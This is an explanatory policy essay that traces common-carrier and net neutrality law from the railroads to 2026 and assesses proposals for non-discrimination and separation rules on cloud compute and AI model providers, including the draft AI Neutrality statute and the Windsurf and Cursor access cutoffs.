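# Net neutrality and common carriage as models for neutrality rules on AI compute and AI models

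## Common carriage and net neutrality from the railroads to 2026

Some legal scholars and policy researchers propose requiring companies that sell computing power or access to AI models to treat customers in similar circumstances alike. Telephone companies have long had to do this, and American broadband providers have had to at times. Under such a rule, a cloud company or AI developer could still charge more for heavier use or turn away a dangerous customer, but it could not cut off, slow down or overcharge a customer for being a competitor.

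Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which many developers rent from cloud providers. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which other firms can build many different applications. Those firms usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. The duty is called compute neutrality when it applies to cloud providers and AI neutrality when it applies to model providers, as in a draft statute of 2026. Neither duty concerns political balance in a model's answers.

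### What a common carrier had to do

Before electronic networks existed, English common law put a "duty to deal" on essential services such as ferries and inns. In Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, gives the example of a ferryman who, without this duty, could turn away a farmer's crop because the local lord wanted his own produce favoured. Lawyers call a business under this kind of duty a common carrier. The developed form of this duty required common carriers to serve all comers, publish their prices and keep to them, and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers.

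It has never been clear which businesses should owe common carrier duties. In *Net Neutrality and Nondiscrimination Norms in Telecommunications*, Lyons lists package carriers, taxis, railroads, inns, grain elevators and utilities, and gives market power, necessity, network architecture and historical accident as the reasons. Critics such as Christopher Yoo and Blake Reid criticize the whole category for being so loosely defined.

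Congress turned the common-law duty into a system of regulation for railroads with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Large shippers, Standard Oil above all, had obtained secret rebates that small shippers could not get. The Act required railroads to charge just and reasonable rates and to publish them, forbade them to charge one shipper more than another for the same kind of service under similar conditions, and set up a commission to hear complaints.

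Requiring equal rates did little to stop a railroad from favoring its own coal mine. The railroad could charge its mine and a rival's mine the same freight rate, but its own mine's payment stayed within the business, while the rival's was a real cost. Congress responded with the Hepburn Act of 1906, whose "commodities clause" barred railroads from hauling across state lines goods that they had produced or owned, apart from timber and supplies for their own operations. This was an early form of structural separation, a rule that bars a company from owning businesses that compete with the customers of its infrastructure. The Supreme Court soon narrowed the clause, holding in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909) that a railroad could carry the coal of a company whose shares it owned. Railroads could therefore often avoid the ban by holding their mines through a separate company.

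The Communications Act of 1934 applied the railroads' duties to telephone companies. Section 201 requires carriers to provide service on reasonable request and bans unjust or unreasonable charges and practices. Section 202 forbids "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges, practices, facilities or services for "like communication service". It also forbids undue preferences for any person, class of persons or place.

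A section 202 complaint goes through three steps, which Lyons sets out from the case law:

1. The complainant shows that the two services are alike, which means functionally equivalent: no difference between them matters in practice to customers.
2. The complainant shows that the carrier treated buyers of the two services differently, typically in price.
3. The burden then moves to the carrier, which has to show that the difference is reasonable, for instance because one customer costs more to serve.

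Much depends on the first step, whether the services are alike. When AT&T gave a discount to customers who bought several services in a bundle, it argued that these customers bought in volume and were cheaper to serve. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled that a difference in cost does not make two services unlike. In a related case, the court accepted that the bundle was a different product because its buyers had given up some control over how AT&T provisioned their lines. Carriers could also negotiate individual contracts below the published price, so long as they offered the same terms to anyone else willing and able to meet them. Section 202 therefore never required one price or one level of service, and it gives carriers an incentive to make their products just different enough to avoid comparison.

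### Telephone lines and data processing

By the 1960s, data-processing firms were selling time on central computers to businesses that dialled in over telephone lines. The telephone companies could sell the same service, which made them potential rivals of their own customers. This created a risk of self-preferencing, in which a provider favours its own products over those of customers who compete with it. The FCC addressed this risk in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries.

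The FCC's first Computer Inquiry, which ended in 1971, let the larger carriers sell data processing only through a separate company with its own books, staff and equipment. The second, in 1980, distinguished "basic" service, which only transmits a customer's information, from "enhanced" service, in which computers act on that information. The FCC kept basic service under common carriage and left enhanced service unregulated. AT&T had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary, and carriers that owned lines had to offer rivals the underlying transmission on the same terms they gave themselves. A third inquiry, in 1986, began to replace the separate subsidiary with accounting and access rules.

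These rules greatly affected the market for internet access, which the FCC had not had in mind. Lyons explains that a telephone company that offered internet access had to open its wires to competing providers such as America Online. In the Brookings article, Wheeler credits common carriage with the existence of the internet, since the early dial-up services ran over lines whose owners could not refuse them or charge them extra.

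### Wu's argument and the fight over a definition

The FCC kept broadband out of this regime by classifying cable internet as an unregulated service in 2002 and doing the same for internet access over telephone lines in 2005. The law professor Tim Wu published "Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination" in 2003.

Wu was more concerned with innovation than with price. The internet forwards packets of data on a "best efforts" basis, whatever they contain, so anyone who puts a program on a server can reach every user without a network owner's permission. But cable and telephone companies also sell television and calls, so they have reason to hobble applications that replace them. Wu proposed a right for users to attach any harmless device and run any harmless application, with a matching freedom for innovators to supply them. In a letter to the FCC that year, Wu and Lawrence Lessig compared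 the network to the electricity grid, which works with any maker's toaster, and warned that prioritising some traffic would bring "survival-of-the-favored". Opponents replied that each reachable site makes a broadband connection more valuable, so providers have little to gain from blocking, and that antitrust law covers the exceptions. They also pointed out that best-efforts delivery serves video calls and games badly, because these need packets to arrive at a steady pace. *Title II* (Fruits and Hurwitz, 2024) quotes Wu's proposal in order to criticise what grew out of it.

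The FCC's power to act on Wu's idea depended on how the law classified broadband. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which adopted much of the FCC's basic/enhanced distinction, defines a "telecommunications service" as one that transmits information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user picks. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications. Only telecommunications services fall under Title II of the Communications Act, which includes sections 201 and 202, and the FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides them. Broadband has features of both categories because it carries packets unchanged but also comes with functions such as looking up addresses and storing copies of popular pages. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court deferred to the FCC's choice between the two, which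 meant that a later commission could change the classification.

In 2008 the FCC ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The D.C. Circuit threw out the order in April 2010 because the FCC had no express authority over broadband, which it classified as an information service. That December the FCC adopted general rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination but kept that classification. Verizon sued, and in January 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down those rules because they amounted to common carriage and the FCC had not declared broadband providers to be common carriers.

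In February 2015, under Wheeler, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. It banned blocking, throttling (the deliberate slowing of particular traffic) and paid priority, and added a catch-all standard of conduct. This time the court upheld the rules.

The 2015 order was stricter than the old telephone law on paid priority but looser on prices. Lyons had already objected to the 2010 rules that the Post Office, clearly a common carrier, may charge more for priority mail, while a broadband provider could hardly sell priority to a website at all. Nachbar (2019), in *The Peculiar Case of State Network Neutrality Regulation*, observes that none of the federal neutrality rules stopped a provider from charging a monopoly price or did anything to bring in competitors. An AI provider under a duty modelled on section 202 could sell a faster tier to anyone who paid, but a ban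 on paid priority might forbid this.

In December 2017 the FCC returned broadband to the information-service class and dropped the net neutrality rules. On 25 April 2024 a new majority reversed the classification and restored the rules. The Sixth Circuit set the 2024 order aside in January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The Supreme Court had told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the definitions itself and concluded that broadband is an information service. *A Farewell to Net Neutrality* welcomes the outcome as good for the digital economy. A future commission will find it hard to restore the rules by reclassifying broadband again, so bringing them back would probably take an act of Congress.

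### California's law and the 2026 funding condition

States adopted their own rules after the 2017 repeal. California's law, SB 822, signed on 30 September 2018, recreates most of the 2015 rules and adds to them. The Justice Department sued the same day, and the providers' trade associations sued within days. Nachbar thought the law unconstitutional because its real object was the national market for online content, not connections in California. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the federal repeal but struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state rules, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block SB 822. The FCC had given up much of its power to stop the states when it disclaimed Title II authority over broadband.

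The newest challenge to state net neutrality rules comes from the conditions on federal broadband grants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an arm of the Commerce Department, runs a $42.45 billion broadband grant programme called BEAD. In October 2025, the agency's head announced that providers in the programme would be exempt from state net neutrality rules, as Roth (2025) reported in Broadband Breakfast. Under Section 50 of the grant terms, which NTIA (2025) issued that November, a state must not enforce such rules against a provider that receives BEAD money, or its affiliates, anywhere in the state, even in areas the grant does not fund. States must also write this commitment into each provider's contract, and NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) tells providers that this gives them an enforceable contractual right. The commitment lasts as long as the federal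 interest in the project, which Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026) put at 14 years for California.

In early November 2026, California became the last state to accept its share of the money, $1.4 billion, but it disputed the net neutrality condition (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). According to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the state's utilities commission wrote that it could not waive mandatory legal duties or bind other California authorities, and that it would sign contracts with providers only if the two sides settled their disagreements. NTIA replied that the award terms are the entire agreement. SB 822 remains law, but nobody yet knows whether the state can enforce it against providers that take the money.

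### Evidence on blocking and on investment

The record of outright blocking is short, and the FCC's 2010 order could cite only three episodes. Madison River, a small telephone company, faced an investigation in 2005 for blocking internet calls that competed with its own service, and settled. Comcast slowed BitTorrent by sending users forged requests to end the connection that appeared to come from the other user, and denied doing so until outside tests proved it. AT&T limited iPhone applications such as Skype. Opponents argued that such a short list proved the rules were "a solution in search of a problem". Verizon's lawyer weakened that argument by telling the D.C. Circuit that the company would be exploring discriminatory arrangements if the 2010 rules were not in place.

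Throttling is better documented. Wheeler's Brookings article cites a 2019 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Massachusetts that found wireless carriers slowing selected video services around the clock, whether or not the network was busy. In his best-known example, Verizon slowed a California fire department's connection during a huge wildfire in 2018 because the department had used up a data allowance. This example is weaker because the 2015 ban on throttling covered only slowing that singled out particular content, applications or devices.

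Studies of net neutrality's effect on investment contradict each other. Ford, in *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, estimated that American telecommunications investment from 2011 to 2015 was 20 to 30 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, at about $126 billion a year instead of $160 billion or more. Ford (2018), in *Regulation and investment in the U.S. telecommunications industry*, applied a difference-in-differences design to government data. This method compares the change in an industry's investment after a given date with the change in industries the policy did not affect, and attributes the difference to the policy. Ford's work strongly influenced the 2017 repeal. In its 2024 draft order, the FCC gave the paper "no probative value". Ford reran the analysis with revised data and, in a reply published by the Phoenix Center, again reported large negative effects.

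Hooton's *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* instead used filings from all telecommunications firms registered with the US securities regulator from 2009 to 2018. It found no effect on new capital spending from the rule changes of 2010, 2015 and 2017. Hooton was chief economist of the Internet Association, a trade group of web companies that favoured the rules. The association's earlier paper, *An empirical investigation of the impacts of net neutrality*, had also found no slowdown in investment compared with other rich countries. However, the research that NTIA cites for its grant condition includes a cross-country study by Briglauer and colleagues that reports a "significant and strong negative impact" on fibre investment.

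Ford's estimate covers a period that starts in 2011, but broadband did not come under Title II until 2015. For most of those years, the estimate can reflect only the fear of reclassification, which the FCC had first raised as a possibility in 2010. That fear could well have reduced spending, but a shortfall of a fifth or more is hard to reconcile with what the companies told investors. In December 2014, shortly before the FCC adopted the rules, Verizon's chief financial officer told a Wall Street conference that "this does not influence the way we invest".

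## Cloud neutrality and the antimonopoly case for regulating AI, 2019 to 2025

Calls to impose duties on cloud companies like those of telephone companies predate the AI boom. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) traces them to at least 2008, two years after Amazon launched the first modern cloud service. *Cloud Infrastructure-as-a-Service as an Essential Facility* (Benzina, 2019) made a legal case for such duties at a time when customers mainly used the cloud to host websites, test software and run internal business systems.

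Infrastructure-as-a-service providers rent out processors, storage and networking, on which customers run their own software. Benzina argued that a few companies would keep control of this market because large providers spread huge building costs over many customers, and switching providers is costly and risky. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sold software that competed with their cloud customers' products. They could make customers take the software along with the computing (tying), or squeeze a rival by charging it high prices for computing while selling their own finished product cheaply. Benzina thought American antitrust law was poorly suited to these problems, and suggested that regulators might look to public utility rules for open and fair access.

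### Machine learning as a natural monopoly

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, extended the argument to the models themselves in *Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly* (2022). A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, as with a town's water mains. Machine learning has the cost pattern of a natural monopoly because training a model is expensive but each additional use is cheap.

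Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $100 million to train, roughly the GPT-4 estimate repeated in Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, and that each query costs one cent to answer. A single firm answering a billion queries spends $110 million, or 11 cents a query. If two firms each train a model and split the queries, together they spend $210 million, or 21 cents a query.

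Data adds to the leader's advantage. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) later summarised the argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the first application in a market collects fresh data from real users before any competitor does. This data improves its answers, which brings in more users and more data. The loop should be strongest in systems that keep learning from use.

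Slawson names two forces that push the other way: extra computing power and data bring smaller gains once a model is good enough, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. Both help newcomers match last year's model more than they help them match the best one. Customers also want different things from models, so several firms may survive by selling different products, even if one firm could supply the market more cheaply.

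The choice of remedy depends partly on whether the market is a natural monopoly. If it is, breaking up the leader or subsidising rivals wastes money on duplicate training runs, and the traditional response is to regulate the leader's prices and terms. If the market has room for several firms, it may be enough to prevent the owners of computing power from deciding which ones succeed.

### Four layers of the AI industry

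Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argue that parts of the AI industry are already oligopolies, markets with a few dominant sellers, and that the same few companies are spreading across the whole industry. Their argument does not depend on AI being a natural monopoly. In their article, they divide the industry into four layers, each dependent on those below it, and consider where a non-discrimination duty could apply.

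| Layer | What it supplies | Market structure in 2023–24 | What non-discrimination would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip business; TSMC made its chips; only ASML made the machines needed for the most advanced ones | Designers and manufacturers serve customers equally, at least while chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated | Providers accept all comers, publish uniform prices and treat all businesses that build on them alike |
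| Models | Data, foundation models, and the hubs and APIs that give access to them | One or a few models likely for each type of use | Application developers get equal access to models and APIs; model developers get equal access to data that is for sale |
| Applications | The products people use | Many firms, some of them owned by model providers | No duty proposed: these firms are the customers that the other duties protect |

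A question typed into ChatGPT at the time went through all four layers. The application called OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured. Google had its own chips, cloud, models and applications.

A company in this position can charge outside developers more than its own application teams, give its own teams early access to better versions of a model, or refuse to serve a rival. It can also watch which customers' products succeed and copy them. In 2019, for instance, Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database. Investors who expect copying may stop funding startups near a dominant platform's business, an area that venture capitalists call the "kill zone". Customers find it hard to leave, partly because cloud providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out.

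Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about outages that take down many services at once, about inequality, and about a few companies' influence over public debate. A non-discrimination duty would do little about any of these.

Most of the article's evidence comes from chips, clouds and older platforms. During a chip shortage, for example, TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of other customers'. For AI models, the article mostly predicts that companies will behave the same way. Its one early case is from 2023, when Microsoft threatened to stop licensing its search data to rival search engines if they used the data to train their own AI.

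### Rules in advance or antitrust suits

Antitrust law already forbids monopolists from excluding competitors, so a separate duty needs justification. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines so far that customers of AI companies would rarely win. A plaintiff challenging below-cost pricing must show that the defendant could later recover its losses. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to deal with them at wholesale.

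The "essential facilities" doctrine in Benzina's title has not been much more successful. Under the lower courts' version, a monopolist must share a facility if competitors cannot feasibly duplicate it, the monopolist has denied them access, and sharing is feasible. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court declined to adopt or reject the doctrine and warned that forced sharing may weaken the incentive to invest.

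Even a winnable antitrust case takes years and covers only one company's conduct. The best-placed plaintiffs may also prefer not to sue, since they depend on the defendant for computing power or a model. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want rules that apply before any harm occurs, with an expert agency to adjust them. They would keep antitrust enforcement, and they accept that badly designed rules can keep newcomers out.

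Opponents say that AI changes too fast for such rules. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that products change quickly but the industry's structure does not, and that regulators who wait will face companies with the political power to block them. Cloud market shares support this reply. Slawson puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 32, 23 and 10 percent in 2023, and Ramzanali puts them at 31, 24 and 11 percent at the end of 2024.

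The model layer has been less settled. By September 2025, Ramzanali counted Anthropic, founded in 2021, among the three leading model providers. Newcomers can evidently become leading providers, although Anthropic did so with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

### Why open models may not be enough

If anyone can download a capable model, an application developer can leave a provider that mistreats it. Some scholars and companies therefore expect open-source models to spread power and reduce the need for regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt this, partly because "open" covers a wide range of terms. The Llama 3.1 licence, for instance, required Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users. More importantly, running even a free model at large scale usually means renting computing power from the same few cloud companies, which can favour their own models over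 the open ones they host.

Openness can also serve a dominant company. Google gives away Android, which draws developers to its platform, yet Android and Apple's iOS remain the only two serious choices for phones. The article's other examples are less convincing. One is Linux's failure to displace Windows on desktop computers, but Linux runs most of the world's servers, including much of the cloud.

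Open models probably limit what a model provider can charge, because its customers can switch to them. They help a customer much less when the problem is with the cloud company.

### Non-discrimination, rate regulation and separation

Narechania and Sitaraman support non-discrimination rules but say that on their own these "may be second-best strategies" against self-preferencing. They prefer structural separation, especially between the cloud and the layers that run on it. To enforce equal treatment, a regulator must audit prices and service or rely on complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. A separation rule is easier to check because owning the forbidden business is itself the violation. They would still let one company own both chip and cloud businesses for now, because designing the two together may bring technical benefits.

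An equal-treatment rule can also fail when a provider follows it exactly. Suppose a company owns a model and sells an application built on it. Each use of the model costs the company $3, and it charges every application $10, including its own. Running the application costs another $4, and customers pay $12 for it.

A rival takes in $12 and pays out $14 on every unit, so it loses $2. The provider's own application loses the same $2 on paper. But the provider also makes $7 on the model, so overall it earns $5. An auditor would find identical prices, and the rival would still go out of business. Railroads that owned coal mines had the same advantage before the Hepburn Act.

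Rate regulation would change the $10 charge. The rival makes money at any charge below $8. If the regulator set the charge at $5, the rival would earn $3 a unit, while the provider would earn $2 each time a rival used the model and still earn $5 on each sale of its own. Choosing the charge is difficult because it has to help pay for training the model as well as cover the $3 cost of running it. Nobody will fund the next model if the regulator allows too little for training, but the squeeze will continue if it allows too much.

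Separation would change who receives the $10 but not the amount. The application business, now under different owners, would actually lose $2 a unit. No application could survive on those terms, so either application prices would have to rise above $14 or the model company would have to charge less than $8. The model company would no longer gain when one application beat another, but it could still overcharge all of them or turn some away. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore see non-discrimination, sometimes with rate regulation, as a useful addition to separation where a company is dominant.

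Some economists doubt that a provider would attempt such a squeeze. If it charged $8, it would earn $5 on each sale by a rival, the same as on each of its own sales. If the rival could run its application for $3 instead of $4, the provider could charge nearly $9 and earn more. On this view, a monopolist gains nothing by driving out good customers. Narechania and Sitaraman respond that even people who generally accept this theory recognise exceptions, as when a gatekeeper holds up new applications to extract more revenue from them. A provider might also accept lower profits now if it expected the developer of a successful application to switch to another model later or build its own.

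### What the compute proposals would require

When chips are scarce, customers have to worry about getting the computing power they have paid for, as well as about its price. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, studied this problem in a January 2025 report on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. At the time, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic.

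According to Ramzanali, the FTC found that these deals gave the cloud companies a share of revenue, some control, exclusive rights and access to information, and committed the developers to spending on their partner's cloud. Cloud companies gave better prices to partners, especially those they had invested in. One cloud provider gave a large AI partner priority over a startup for scarce chips.

Whether a neutrality rule would cover the startup's case depends heavily on what "similarly situated" means. A supplier may have good reason to serve a very large customer first, and a rule that allowed for differences in volume might permit what happened. But a provider that owns part of the large customer also has a reason to favour it that is unrelated to volume, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason led to the decision.

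Ramzanali's blueprint, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in September 2025, would address this by banning particular practices as well as discrimination in general. Cloud providers could not discriminate in access, price or quality of service among similarly situated customers who seek lawful and reasonable use. They also could not give preferred customers priority when supply is limited, charge egress fees, bundle cloud services with unrelated products, or use customers' private data to copy their products. They would have to disclose their policies on pricing, discounts, refusing service and who gets resources first.

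The blueprint would also ban free credits for new customers and discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. This is stricter than the old telephone law, which allowed individually negotiated contracts. Ramzanali objects that cloud companies use private discounts to hide their real prices and make switching harder. A ban would remove both problems, but startups that now get free computing would have to pay for it.

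The same draft bill contains a separation rule that would take effect twelve months after enactment. A company selling cloud infrastructure, or the development platforms that run on it, could not own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software. It could still use AI to improve its own cloud operations. A beneficial interest includes access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions, so the ban could cover partnerships as well as subsidiaries, which would make it harder to evade than the Hepburn Act was.

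The rule would cover cloud companies of every size, but not a company such as Meta that builds data centres for its own use. It would also be harder to administer than one would expect from Narechania and Sitaraman's general argument. Amazon alone advertised 356 cloud products in 2025, and Ramzanali expects an agency to decide how the rule applies to each category.

In the Texas Intellectual Property Law Journal, Slawson uses "compute neutrality" for a goal closer to ordinary antitrust. Under this goal, suppliers would act in the interest of their computing business by selling to whoever will pay, and would not use scarce computing power to help an AI partner win. Under the test a court applied in *FTC v. Facebook*, a refusal to deal is illegal only if the two companies had dealt before, the monopolist still sells the product to others, and it gave up short-term profit with no conceivable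 purpose except to harm competition.

If Microsoft stopped renting computing power to OpenAI's rivals and used it to improve its own models very slightly, Slawson thinks Microsoft would probably win in court, because even a small improvement is a conceivable business purpose.

Slawson would therefore have Congress extend liability to refusals of new customers, and let plaintiffs win with clear and convincing evidence that harming competition was one of the motives. AI companies would have to disclose their models' test results and how much computing power they used in training. An agency could use these disclosures to spot a supplier that turned away paying customers while it kept putting chips into a model that had stopped improving. Slawson would also limit the length of deals that trade computing power for exclusive use of a model, treat minority stakes in AI companies much like mergers,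 and apply stricter merger review across the supply chain. If all this failed, the government could set up its own chip company and use its sales to press cloud providers to be neutral.

A cloud provider would have much more freedom under Slawson's proposals than under Ramzanali's. It could own an AI developer, give discounts and keep its chips for itself if it had a good enough reason. But enforcement would still depend on lawsuits about a company's motives, a process that Narechania and Sitaraman consider too slow. Slawson concedes that favouritism inside a single company is especially hard to detect. When a cloud division supplies the same company's AI division, there is no real sale, and the true price is whatever the company could have earned by selling the computing power to someone else.

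### Cloud measures in the UK and the EU

European governments have focused on making it easier to leave a cloud provider, which helps a mistreated customer only if another provider will treat it better. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023 and in application since 12 September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and, as adopted, bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts self-preferencing by the largest platforms.

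In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom found in October 2023 that the cloud infrastructure market was "not working well". The Competition and Markets Authority then held its own inquiry. In July 2025 the inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the authority set conduct rules for each company.

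## The model neutrality proposals of 2025 and 2026

Windsurf sells a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on a user's instructions. Its users can choose among several companies' models, and in early 2025 it recommended Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut nearly all of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. Supporters of a neutrality rule for models have since used the episode as their main example.

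The first press reports that OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion appeared on 5 May, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice of the cut. Windsurf made this public on 3 June in a post now available as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) (Cognition later bought Windsurf). Windsurf could get some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough. It removed free users' access to the affected models unless they supplied their own Anthropic account, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount as a substitute. It also said it had always been willing to pay.

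Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and he also cited a shortage of computing power. Anthropic did not mention that its own coding agent, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf.

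The OpenAI deal then collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition bought the rest of the company on 14 July. Two days later, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that Anthropic had not supplied directly to Windsurf when the model launched. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) calls this a truce. Anthropic was adding capacity at the time, but the speed of the change suggests that the capacity shortage had mattered less than who would own Windsurf.

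### Later cases and the providers' terms

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to Wired's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety before releasing GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic called this a breach of its terms, while OpenAI described the testing as standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

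In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a staff memo in which an xAI co-founder passed on Cursor's explanation that Anthropic had a new policy for all its major competitors. xAI used Claude through Cursor rather than buying it directly from Anthropic, so a rule that protected only direct customers would not have helped xAI.

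The large providers all reserve the right to do this, but their terms differ in scope. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) compares them. Google forbids using its services to develop competing models, and OpenAI forbids using its models' output for that purpose. Anthropic forbids customers from building any "competing product or service" without its approval. Since Anthropic sells tools for coding, legal work and finance, it could apply this wording to many of the businesses that pay for Claude.

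OpenAI was the next to cut off a customer. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and that Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra. Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice, the maximum its contract provided for.

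OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it cannot trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It says that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It does not accuse Cursor of any wrongdoing. Cursor could probably absorb the loss of OpenAI's models, because they accounted for about 5 percent of its traffic, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*. An Anthropic co-founder also promised the same day to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

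### The draft statute of January 2026

*AI Neutrality* ends with a draft law. Its general rule borrows heavily from section 202, the telephone-era ban on discrimination. A provider could not make "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges or practices. The draft defines charges to include discounts and free trials, and practices to include access, speed, rate limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use.

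The draft's differences from section 202 matter more than what it borrows. Section 202 asks for a comparison of services ("like communication service"), while the draft asks for a comparison of customers ("similarly situated customers"). A model provider facing a complaint would therefore point to differences between its customers rather than its products, and the draft doesn't define "similarly situated". The draft also keeps section 202's ban on undue preferences but drops its ban on undue "prejudice or disadvantage", although those words better describe the treatment of a single excluded customer such as Windsurf.

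The draft has no equivalent of section 201, which requires carriers to provide service on reasonable request at reasonable prices. A provider would comply with the draft even if it overcharged every customer equally, or if it closed its API and kept its best model for its own applications.

The next paragraph of the draft extends the duty to customers that the provider owns or has invested in, customers that have invested in the provider, and customers with which it has a "partnership or other affiliation". OpenAI's startup fund, for example, invested in Harvey, a legal-software company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not give Harvey better terms than it gives a similar legal startup. The draft less clearly covers a provider's own products. Ramzanali and Rajan say that the rule should apply to a provider's own uses, but the text refers only to "customers", and a tool such as Claude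 Code, built by Anthropic's staff, is not obviously a customer of Anthropic. A court might interpret the word broadly, but the draft should cover a provider's own products explicitly because they are the rule's most important application.

The draft then bans five practices outright:

- selling access to a model in a bundle with a product that the model does not need;
- giving affiliates priority when computing power or other resources are short;
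- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- using a customer's private business information to compete with its application;
- making access to the provider's products conditional on any of these practices.

Unlike the general rule, these bans do not contain the word "unreasonable", so a provider could not defend itself by showing a good reason for its conduct. The ban on bundles could therefore cover many products, possibly including an office suite with a built-in model.

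Providers would also have to publish their policies on refusing service, all their prices and discounts, and their rules for deciding whose requests get priority. This is milder than Ramzanali's earlier blueprint for cloud companies, which would ban free credits and discounts for committed spending. A model provider could still offer both if similar customers got the same offer and the offer was public.

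The exceptions let a provider comply with laws and court orders, and refuse companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on federal sanctions, export-control or security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend a further exception for fraud, misuse and security threats, but they have drafted it badly. The section begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require" a provider to do several things, including "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this means that providers need not protect against misuse, but it does not let them cut off a customer to do so. A provider that turned away a dangerous customer would have to argue that its refusal was reasonable under the general rule.

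### Who the draft would cover

The draft applies to anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and to anyone who owns or controls such a provider. It sets no threshold of size, revenue or market power. It also defines a foundation model broadly, as a component of an information system that uses AI to produce outputs from inputs. That definition would cover a spam filter, and probably also Windsurf, which offered its users a version of Claude it had adapted. Earlier in the report, Ramzanali and Rajan quote a much narrower definition, which requires the model to be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

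This breadth does not fit well with the case for the rule, which rests on the power of a few gatekeepers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. A startup with ten customers would also have to publish every discount, although it has no such power.

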